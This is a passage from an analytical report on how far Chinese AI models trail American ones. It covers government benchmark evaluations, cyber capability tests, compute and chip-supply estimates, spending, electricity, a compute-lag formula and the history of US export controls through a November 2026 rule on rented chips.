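The gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 depends heavily on how the tests are weighted. It averages 14 points over the nine tests, but 20 if each of the five fields counts equally, as in CAISI's fit. The gap grows because the three mathematics tests, on which nearly every model scores above 90, then make up a fifth of the total instead of a third. Weighting each test equally gives mathematics more influence only because it has more tests, but weighting each field equally bases a fifth of the result on a single puzzle collection.

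CAISI's next full evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), covers a model that Z.ai released on 16 June. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at that date, and its overall level was similar to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, so the lag was six months, two months shorter than V4's.

GLM-5.2 did not do much better than V4 on the tests both took. It scored 75.3 on SWE-Bench Verified against V4's 73.6, 74.5 on FrontierScience against 73.5, and 41.7 on PortBench against 43.8. Its clearest gain was on the hacking challenges, where it scored 39.3 against an estimated 32. CAISI had also dropped ARC-AGI-2, its only test of abstract reasoning, on which V4 was 33 points behind GPT-5.5. Leaving that field out of V4's results cuts the average gap from 20 points to 17. Some of the improvement from eight months to six therefore probably comes from the change in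 tests rather than from better models.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI's PortBench result doesn't support that, since the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60. On the mathematics tests, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 the benefit of Z.ai's own special prompt, without which the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower.

Another weakness is that the formula gives each model a single ability score, which cannot show that V4 was better than Opus 4.6 at mathematics but worse at hacking. The eight-month figure is an average over fields with different lags.

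Evidence from outside government nevertheless supports the figure. Epoch's index also shows a Chinese model first reaching GPT-5's level in April 2026, although the model on that index was GLM-5.1.

### Hacking tests in Britain and America

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), UK AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months, compared with the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. The estimate covers only cybersecurity and open-weight models rather than Chinese ones, although both of the leading models the institute chose were Chinese.

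The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks that range from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4 did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model even when it was new. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model may also stall because it cannot carry out a long plan, even if it is good at hacking.

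The two governments' findings agree closely. Using different tests, CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, compared with six months overall. The shorter lag looks surprising given how far GLM-5.2 trails in raw scores. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on it, compared with 40.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

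Both results can be true because the American laboratories made an unusually large jump in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up with February's models after a lag of only four months, but the frontier had since moved a long way. Chinese laboratories may need longer than that to match April's models, and UK AISI warns against reading its result as a forecast.

Kimi K3 was the next model measured against that jump, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

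| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | |
| ExploitBench tasks with full control of the target | 0 of 41 | | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 performed clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the leading models. It finished the network attack in one attempt out of ten, whereas the two most reliable closed models had finished it in six and seven. K3's overall cyber score is very uncertain because its hosting arrangements allowed only some of the tests, and the score rests on the 41 ExploitBench tasks alone. Benchmark scores also vary between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in this one and 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report earlier in July. UK AISI and CAISI did not convert K3's results into a lag in months.

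The American developers' system-level safeguards were off for these tests, so the scores reflect what the laboratories have built rather than what the public can use. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an ordinary user might get more help with hacking from K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

The latest of these evaluations is the K3 assessment, which the two institutes updated on 12 August. None of them covers November's Chinese flagships, and later estimates come from other sources. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind, and Ahmed thinks the gap may grow to nine.

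Future government tests of cyber ability will be harder to interpret. Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber functions of their newest models before release. A low score on ExploitBench may therefore mean that a developer removed the skill rather than failed to achieve it.

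### Can one competitor judge the race?

CAISI is part of a government that wants the United States to stay ahead, and it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export rules for chips. Its first evaluation came with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and with the phrase "adversary AI", which the South China Morning Post highlighted in *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, one of the tests on which V4 did worst, so DeepSeek cannot contest that score.

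However, the later reports include findings that an advocate would have left out. CAISI reported that V4 was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on most tests, and its next report estimated a shorter lag for China. It fixed its tests in advance and published its formula, its weights and the scores for each benchmark, so a critic can redo the calculation with other weights. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by even more on the public hacking challenges than on PortBench, so a reader who distrusts PortBench can ignore it.

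The British institute's agreement is also some evidence, since it used its own tasks, but it isn't fully independent. The two institutes work together, and both belong to an international network of government evaluators. CAISI's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* lists the network's ten members, which do not include China. UK AISI also says its testing set-up probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to tune them. That would make the true cyber lag a little shorter than four to seven months.

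## Counting chips, money and electricity on each side

The United States has between 6 and 16 times as much AI computing power as China, depending on what one counts. Compute is the most obvious explanation for the American lead and the easiest to check, because chips show up in company accounts, customs records and court cases. But at the higher ratios, a simple model of how compute turns into capability predicts that Chinese models would be about a year behind, and they are only about seven months behind.

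### How much computing power each country has

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the 8-bit arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 and Huawei's Ascend 910C as about 0.8. The unit ignores memory and software, so the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15 even though its fast memory arguably makes it better than the H100 at inference.

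ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every chip that Chinese organisations had bought, made, smuggled or rented. In April 2026 it estimated the total at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about a seventh of Epoch's estimate of 20 million for the whole world. A colleague instead added up the compute that Chinese firms would need to train and run their models, and this also gave 2.8 million. The match is partly luck, since the colleague admits that this method involves much more guessing.

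Later estimates are higher. In October the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put China's supply at 4.6 million H100e and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. A newer model, in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, puts rented chips in large clusters at 1.2 million and all rented compute at a fifth of the total, which implies a total of at least 6 million. China has added chips since April, but some of the increase in the estimates comes from changes in the models.

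For the United States, the best evidence is on shares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, from customs records and production data, that 72 percent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduced Epoch's data, gives 60 to 63 percent a year for 2022 to 2024, 72 percent for 2025 and 78 percent for the first half of 2026. These shares count chips by location, so a chip in Malaysia that Alibaba rents does not count as Chinese.

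*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. It projects a ratio of 6 or 7 in 2027, or 12 if Washington strictly enforces its controls. IFP's ratio is 16, but that covers training compute only. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the 16 to all AI computing power, which can't be right if IFP's figure of 4.6 million H100e for China is correct, because the United States would then have 74 million. Epoch estimates that the world had 20 million early in the year and expects Nvidia to ship 23 million in all of 2026. Together that is 43 million, and other makers' chips would not make up the difference. If the United States holds 72 percent of those 43 million, its ratio to China is about 7, close to Rhodium's.

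The gap is wider at the largest sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch ranks as the world's largest.

### Where China's chips come from

IFP estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its compute through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, Hindustan Times reported in December. Out of 4.6 million H100e, that is about 1 million rented and 0.9 million smuggled, leaving about 2.7 million for legally bought and Chinese-made chips together. ChinaTalk's April count separates legally bought chips from Chinese-made ones.

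| Source of compute | ChinaTalk's April estimate (H100e) | Range | Share | IFP's share, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports, mostly from Nvidia | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% | over half, together with Chinese-made chips |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% | see above |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% | about 20% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% | nearly 25% |

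The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Almost half of it is the H20. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. Nvidia is now allowed to sell the stronger H200 to China, but Beijing has effectively blocked it to push companies towards Chinese chips. A large number of H200s are said to be sitting in Hong Kong.

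Smuggling is the hardest to measure, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates it in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that close to 300,000 H100e went missing or to China by the end of 2025. Epoch lowers that figure to allow for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then assumes that the authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of the trade, which gives 530,000. The second multiplies the number of vendors on China's grey market by their likely sales and gives 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

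Most of this uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. A single new case can change the estimate. When American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

Trade records suggest that the flow of smuggled chips to China is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Using Chinese government records and company data, Kondi (2026) found in *Covert Compute* that restricted Nvidia chips reached China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia.

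Rented compute is easier to see, because data centres are large and mostly in a few places. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. ChinaTalk cut its estimate of the rented share of China's compute from over a third in April to a fifth in November. But rented chips make up about a third of the compute that China could use to train its best models, because they are mostly newer and sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that IFP expected remote access to reach a third of China's whole supply by the end of 2027, but IFP made that forecast before the November rule on rented chips.

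### What limits Chinese production

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory. China's weak points are the machines that print the logic dies and memory production, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026).

SMIC, the state-backed manufacturer that Huawei relies on, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use for Nvidia's next chip. Huawei's Ascend 950DT therefore does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as a four-year-old H100.

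SMIC's capacity is limited and growing slowly, Hindustan Times reports. But SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it made nothing else, and several million with a much smaller share of its lines. Memory looks like the tighter constraint. In Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which:

- 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity;
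- 430,000 use Samsung memory from Huawei's stockpile, or smuggled memory;
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory;
- 80,000 use smuggled memory in the newest design.

Huawei would have little reason to fit half its chips with slow memory if it had enough fast memory. The stockpile will also run out this year.

China's main memory maker, CXMT, has started to produce HBM3, which South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. This memory is hard to make because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each of a stack's eight layers is good with probability y, the whole stack works with probability y⁸, so a 20 percent yield means each layer is good about 82 percent of the time. Raising that to 95 percent would lift the stack yield to 66 percent, so CXMT's usable output could more than triple without a new factory. This calculation ignores repairs and spare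 circuits, but it shows why Chinese memory supply could improve quickly once engineers solve a few problems.

Even so, Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Its 1.5 million chips come to 880,000 H100e, while Nvidia's 5.9 million come to 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4 percent for 2026, using assumptions about Huawei's output that it considered very aggressive, and expected 2 percent in 2027. The Institute for Progress put Chinese output at 1 to 2 percent of American production. Epoch expects Huawei to stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's output through 2028 if it can use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If it could also smuggle ten times that much memory in 2028, it would reach about 11 percent.

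Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market does not measure how much compute the country has. If imports stop, that share goes to 100 percent even if Chinese factories make no more chips than before. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market this year, while the bank UBS expects them to reach that share of all AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. The two forecasts probably cover different markets.

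### Money

The ratio of American to Chinese spending runs from about 4 to 23, depending on the measure. Three estimates cover most of that range.

Stanford's AI Index counts private investment in AI companies. Stanford put the American total for 2025 at $285.9 billion and cautioned that the Chinese figure probably understates spending because much of the money comes through state-backed funds, Business Today reports. Goldman Sachs projected the capital spending of five American technology companies and four Chinese ones (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026). A research team affiliated with China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, tried to count all AI spending in each country (The Korea Times, *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*, 2026).

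| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2025 (Stanford) | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |
| Capital spending of the largest technology companies, 2026 (Goldman Sachs) | $764 billion | $102 billion | 7.5 |
| All AI-related spending, 2026 (China Finance 40 Forum) | $840 billion | $220 billion | 3.8 |

The ratio of 23 is the worst guide to compute because it leaves out Chinese state spending and what Alibaba and Tencent spend from their own profits. The think tank's lower ratio depends on adding $60 billion of Chinese spending on training and inference to $160 billion of capital spending, which is a fair comparison only if the American total includes the same things. The think tank's team is also in Beijing, which gives it some reason to prefer a small gap.

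A dollar buys less compute in China. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Epoch assumes that Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the Huawei chip delivers, per dollar, less than a third as much arithmetic as the B300 but about the same memory speed. A country that spends a quarter as much and gets less compute per dollar could easily end up with a seventh of the compute.

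American laboratories also have more revenue to pay for further investment. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

### Electricity

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and can connect new data centres faster. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026), a Hungarian business daily's summary of Financial Times reporting, describes Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia, where companies have committed to build about 15 gigawatts of data centres. Power there costs around 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, versus about 0.80 in Beijing. Builders finish a new site in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States.

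American data centres still have 2.3 times the capacity of China's, 56 gigawatts to 24, according to SemiAnalysis. The American lead in compute is much larger, which suggests that the average gigawatt in an American data centre delivers about three times as much AI compute as one in China. This is partly because many data centres, especially in China, do ordinary computing, and partly because Nvidia's newest chips do more arithmetic per watt. China has another 50 gigawatts under construction or announced, but without good chips, cheap power does little to help it build frontier models. If Chinese chip production grows rapidly, electricity could become an advantage for China, because American companies are already struggling to find enough of it.

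### Where the compute goes

Laboratories use compute for training runs, experiments and inference. Experiments are mostly small runs that test whether a change to the design or the data helps. Most ideas fail, so a laboratory that can run more experiments finds improvements faster. Inference brings in the revenue that pays for everything else.

The final training run is a surprisingly small part of the total. Epoch's rough estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and if a cluster keeps 40 percent of that busy, GPT-5 needed

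6.6 × 10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.65 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 21,000 H100s for three months. That is less than half a percent of the 4.6 million H100e that IFP thinks China has. China has had enough chips for a GPT-5 for some time. Chinese firms are short of chips for everything around such a run, and for the much larger runs that American laboratories have done since.

Public figures on how laboratories divide their compute are rare. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to inference. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of the models it released. Inference has probably grown a lot since then, because agents that work for hours use far more tokens than chatbots.

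There is no comparable breakdown for a Chinese laboratory, but the two ratios above allow a rough comparison. If the United States has about 7 times China's total compute and 16 times its training compute, American companies devote more than twice as large a share of their compute to training (16 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.3). This is plausible, since a company with few chips still has to serve its users, which leaves a smaller share for training.

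### What the compute gap predicts

Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, meaning the compute a laboratory uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If compute grows c-fold a year and methods improve a-fold, the leader's effective compute grows (c × a)-fold a year. A follower with the same methods and 1/R of the compute has to wait until growth has made up a factor of R. If L is the lag in years, then (c × a)^L = R, which gives

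L = ln R / ln(c × a)

With c = 5, a = 3 and R = 10, the lag is 2.30 ÷ 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about ten months.

The value of a is the least certain input. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year, but their data ended before reasoning models appeared. The value of c is uncertain too, and probably can't stay at 5 for long. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years, or grows 1.6-fold a year. Fivefold growth therefore also requires about three times as many chips each year, or longer runs. The paper also cites estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles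 every six to ten months, which is only 2.3-fold to fourfold a year.

The table gives the lag for several ratios, once with c × a = 15 and once with slower growth, c × a = 9.

| R | Where the ratio comes from | Lag if c × a = 15 | Lag if c × a = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Rhodium's total compute, 2027 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 10 | Round number | 10 months | 13 months |
| 16 | IFP's training compute | 12 months | 15 months |
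| 18 | GPT-5 against DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 months | 16 months |

The last row uses Epoch's estimates of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.1, two models released two weeks apart in August 2025. The lag grows with the logarithm of R, so with c × a = 15, each doubling of R adds only about three months.

Epoch's average of seven months corresponds to an R of 4.9, so Chinese laboratories have performed as if they had nearly four times as much training compute as the comparison of GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V3.1 suggests.

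Part of the discrepancy comes from the choice of models. DeepSeek-V3.1 was not the best Chinese model of its time. On Epoch's index it was 8 to 11 months behind, depending on whether one counts from the first American model above it or the last one below it, which is closer to the predicted 13 months than seven months is. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released a month later, used an estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which gives an R of 4.4 and a predicted lag of 6.6 months. Its actual lag was between five and six months. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for both GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative, so neither comparison is strong evidence, but in both the Chinese model's lag was shorter than the formula predicts.

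The formula also assumes that training compute determines capability, which is often untrue of single runs. A beta version of xAI's Grok 3 scored 138.7 on Epoch's index after an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 with about 4 × 10²⁴, nearly 90 times less, probably because it had reasoning training and that version of Grok did not. R also changes over time. The rising American share of new chips suggests that it has been growing, which would lengthen the lag.

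The assumption most likely to be wrong is that both sides have the same methods at the same time. If Chinese laboratories had to discover everything themselves with fewer experiments, they would be further behind than the formula predicts. If they can train more efficiently, or learn from the outputs of American models, they would be closer. IFP did a similar calculation and got a lag of 13 months from its ratio of 16, which corresponds to a c × a of about 13. The observed lag is six and a half months, and IFP attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks recovers about half of the gap. But if IFP got that half by subtracting the observed lag from the predicted one, it has credited distillation with everything the formula left out, including cheaper training methods, uncounted compute and any error in c and a.

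## What export controls have shown about how much chips matter

Export controls are the closest thing to an experiment on how much chips matter. The United States has spent four years cutting China's access to advanced chips, which should have widened the American lead if compute explains it. But up to autumn 2026, Chinese models stayed about six or seven months behind, even though Washington tightened the controls several times. The controls cut supply less than their wording suggests, because Chinese firms got close to half of their computing power from rented and smuggled chips. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 targets the rented chips, which should make 2027 a better test than any earlier year.

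### Why cause is hard to establish

Nobody knows how far behind Chinese laboratories would be without the controls, and comparing the years before and after them doesn't help much. OpenAI released GPT-4 only five months after the first controls, so there was hardly any frontier race before them. Chinese companies also stocked up on chips when they expected a new rule, so a rule could increase their supply before reducing it. The Chinese government set up a state fund for the chip industry in 2014, so Chinese chipmaking isn't simply a response to American policy.

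The effect may also be too small to see. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the earlier formula implies that halving a follower's compute lengthens its lag by only about three months. On Epoch's index, the lags between late 2024 and mid-2026 ranged from under four months to over nine, and that variation could easily hide a three-month effect. To lengthen the lag by nine months, the controls would have to cut China's computing power to an eighth of what it would otherwise have been. So the steady lag is only weak evidence that the controls failed, and a rise of a month or two in 2027 would be equally weak evidence that they had started to work.

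### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

| Measure | What Washington wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Keep the best AI chips, and the tools to make them, out of China | Nvidia sold China versions with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Stop those sales, and sales to Chinese-owned firms abroad | Nvidia designed the weaker H20, and Chinese firms rented or smuggled better chips |
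| December 2024 | Deny China advanced memory and more chipmaking tools | Huawei drew on a stockpile of Samsung memory |
| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule) | License chip exports to the whole world | BIS never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Stop sales of the H20 | Washington reversed the ban in July |
| January 2026 | Let Nvidia sell the H200 to China under conditions | Beijing in effect blocked imports |
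| November 2026 | Stop Chinese firms from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad | Chinese developers warned of delays |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, and supercomputers and chip factories in China, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The chip limits applied only to chips that were both fast at arithmetic and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but kept their speed on the arithmetic that AI training needs, and sold them legally in China. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind R1, on H800s.

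A year later BIS replaced the link-speed test with a limit on total processing performance (TPP). A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence, and small, dense chips faced lower limits. BIS also kept the 2022 licence requirement for the whole of China (National Law Review, 2023). From 17 November 2023 it applied a licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. An exporter could no longer sell an H100 to Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore without a licence, but could still sell one to a Singaporean company that rented it to Alibaba.

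In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, including some products that foreign firms make with American technology. It is the clearest example of how long a control can take to work. Huawei's stockpile of Samsung memory should run out only this year, about two years after the rule, so Huawei's output in 2025 was too early a test of the rule's effect.

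The AI Diffusion Rule provides no evidence about how much chips matter, because nobody ever had to comply with its main provisions. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, under a tiered system, according to the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In June 2026 it used export powers to order Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreigner access to its two strongest models, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

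The Diffusion Rule created confusion about sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad because it had moved the licence requirement for them into its new worldwide system. When BIS stopped enforcing that system, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, a year after announcing that it would stop enforcement, BIS confirmed that the requirement still applied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). In the meantime, some sellers may have believed that they could legally supply Chinese-owned data centres in countries such as Malaysia. When it confirmed the requirement, BIS still told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had.

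### Chips that Washington allowed and Beijing refused

Nvidia's H20 had a total processing performance (TPP) of about 2,400, half the 2023 export limit. Chinese customers bought 1.5 million of them, equivalent to about 225,000 H100s. The US government stopped the sales in April 2025. *Export control was a failure* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the following month that export controls had led the company to write off "multiple billions of dollars". In July the government promised Nvidia licences, but the company sold few H20s after that, partly because Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying them. A three-month ban on a chip that is better at running models than at training them could hardly have affected benchmark scores.

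BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went much further in January. BIS had presumed it would deny licences for advanced chips bound for China, but it would now consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, but the B200, with about 40,000, does not. One H200 does as much arithmetic as six or seven H20s.

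The conditions are strict. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay American customers' orders, and it can ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to American users. An American laboratory must test the chips before they leave the country. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users, and the application must list those from China and several other countries. BIS began treating remote access as a risk ten months before it restricted rentals.

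Beijing has blocked Nvidia's H200, even though it does about twice as much arithmetic as Huawei's newest chip. That seems to conflict with the view that chips decide everything. Beijing may think a few hundred thousand extra Nvidia chips matter less than Washington thinks they do. But it may just as easily think chips matter so much that China can't depend on a rival for them.

Beijing also gave up little by refusing H200s while a Chinese laboratory could rent Nvidia's newer chips in Malaysia. Under the November rule, it gives up more. Hindustan Times reports that Beijing could let H200s from a stockpile in Hong Kong trickle into the mainland. If it does, that will be good evidence that Chinese laboratories are short of chips, because Beijing would be sacrificing something it wants.

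### The rule on rented chips

A Malaysian company might own a data centre in Johor and rent 10,000 Nvidia chips there to a Chinese laboratory. Before November, BIS had not clearly restricted this. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing power was outside the export rules because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer.

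BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has, since 19 November, required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that the centre will give more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes. China is the most important of these countries, which also include Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop anyone getting round the existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries.

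The data centre's operator also needs a licence if it starts renting to Chinese customers after the chips arrive, so the rule covers chips that are already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This applies even if it rents through an intermediary. If a data centre won't tell its supplier who its customers are, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products and posts.

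The limit of 12 million TPP is about 750 H100 chips. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and TPP multiplies trillions of operations a second by the bit length:

TPP of one H100 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 758

The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 chips for both the H100 and the H200, which has more memory but the same arithmetic speed. The limit is roughly 300 for the B200, which is about two and a half times as fast.

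At 40 percent efficiency, 758 H100s would need nearly seven years to complete a training run the size of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. They could complete DeepSeek-V3.1's much smaller run in about four and a half months. The limit therefore rules out frontier-scale pretraining on unlicensed rented chips, but still allows small models, experiments and some post-training.

Chinese laboratories could stay under the limit by renting 750 chips at each of many separate sites, but they could not join those sites for one large training run. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS counts linked data centres as one if they share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Chinese firms rent about a million H100e abroad, and keeping them all under the limit would take more than 1,300 unlinked sites if each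 site served one customer. The sites would be useful for experiments, which are mostly small, but this would be a very inconvenient way to run a laboratory.

To curb smuggling, the second part of the rule requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates need a licence too, with an exception for approved companies. Malaysia matters most because of the large sites in Johor. BIS also made it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made in foreign factories, since those chips could replace some of the rented computing power.

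Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The American broadcaster VOA reports that BIS will decide each request individually. An operator that continues without a licence faces "future export restrictions", so it may lose access to new chips. Most rented clusters can probably keep running until the deadline, and some may continue with a licence after it. Models released in the spring could therefore still have relied heavily on rented chips.

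The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed a new law. BIS also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about earlier rentals "contestable". BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

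### Megaspeed and Nvidia

BIS released the rule four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, connects the two events. It rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes it as "suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that a former Megaspeed executive helped broker $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed said on 12 November that it takes its obligation to follow American export law "extremely seriously", according to an Associated Press story carried by ChinaTechNews, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security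 concerns* (2026).

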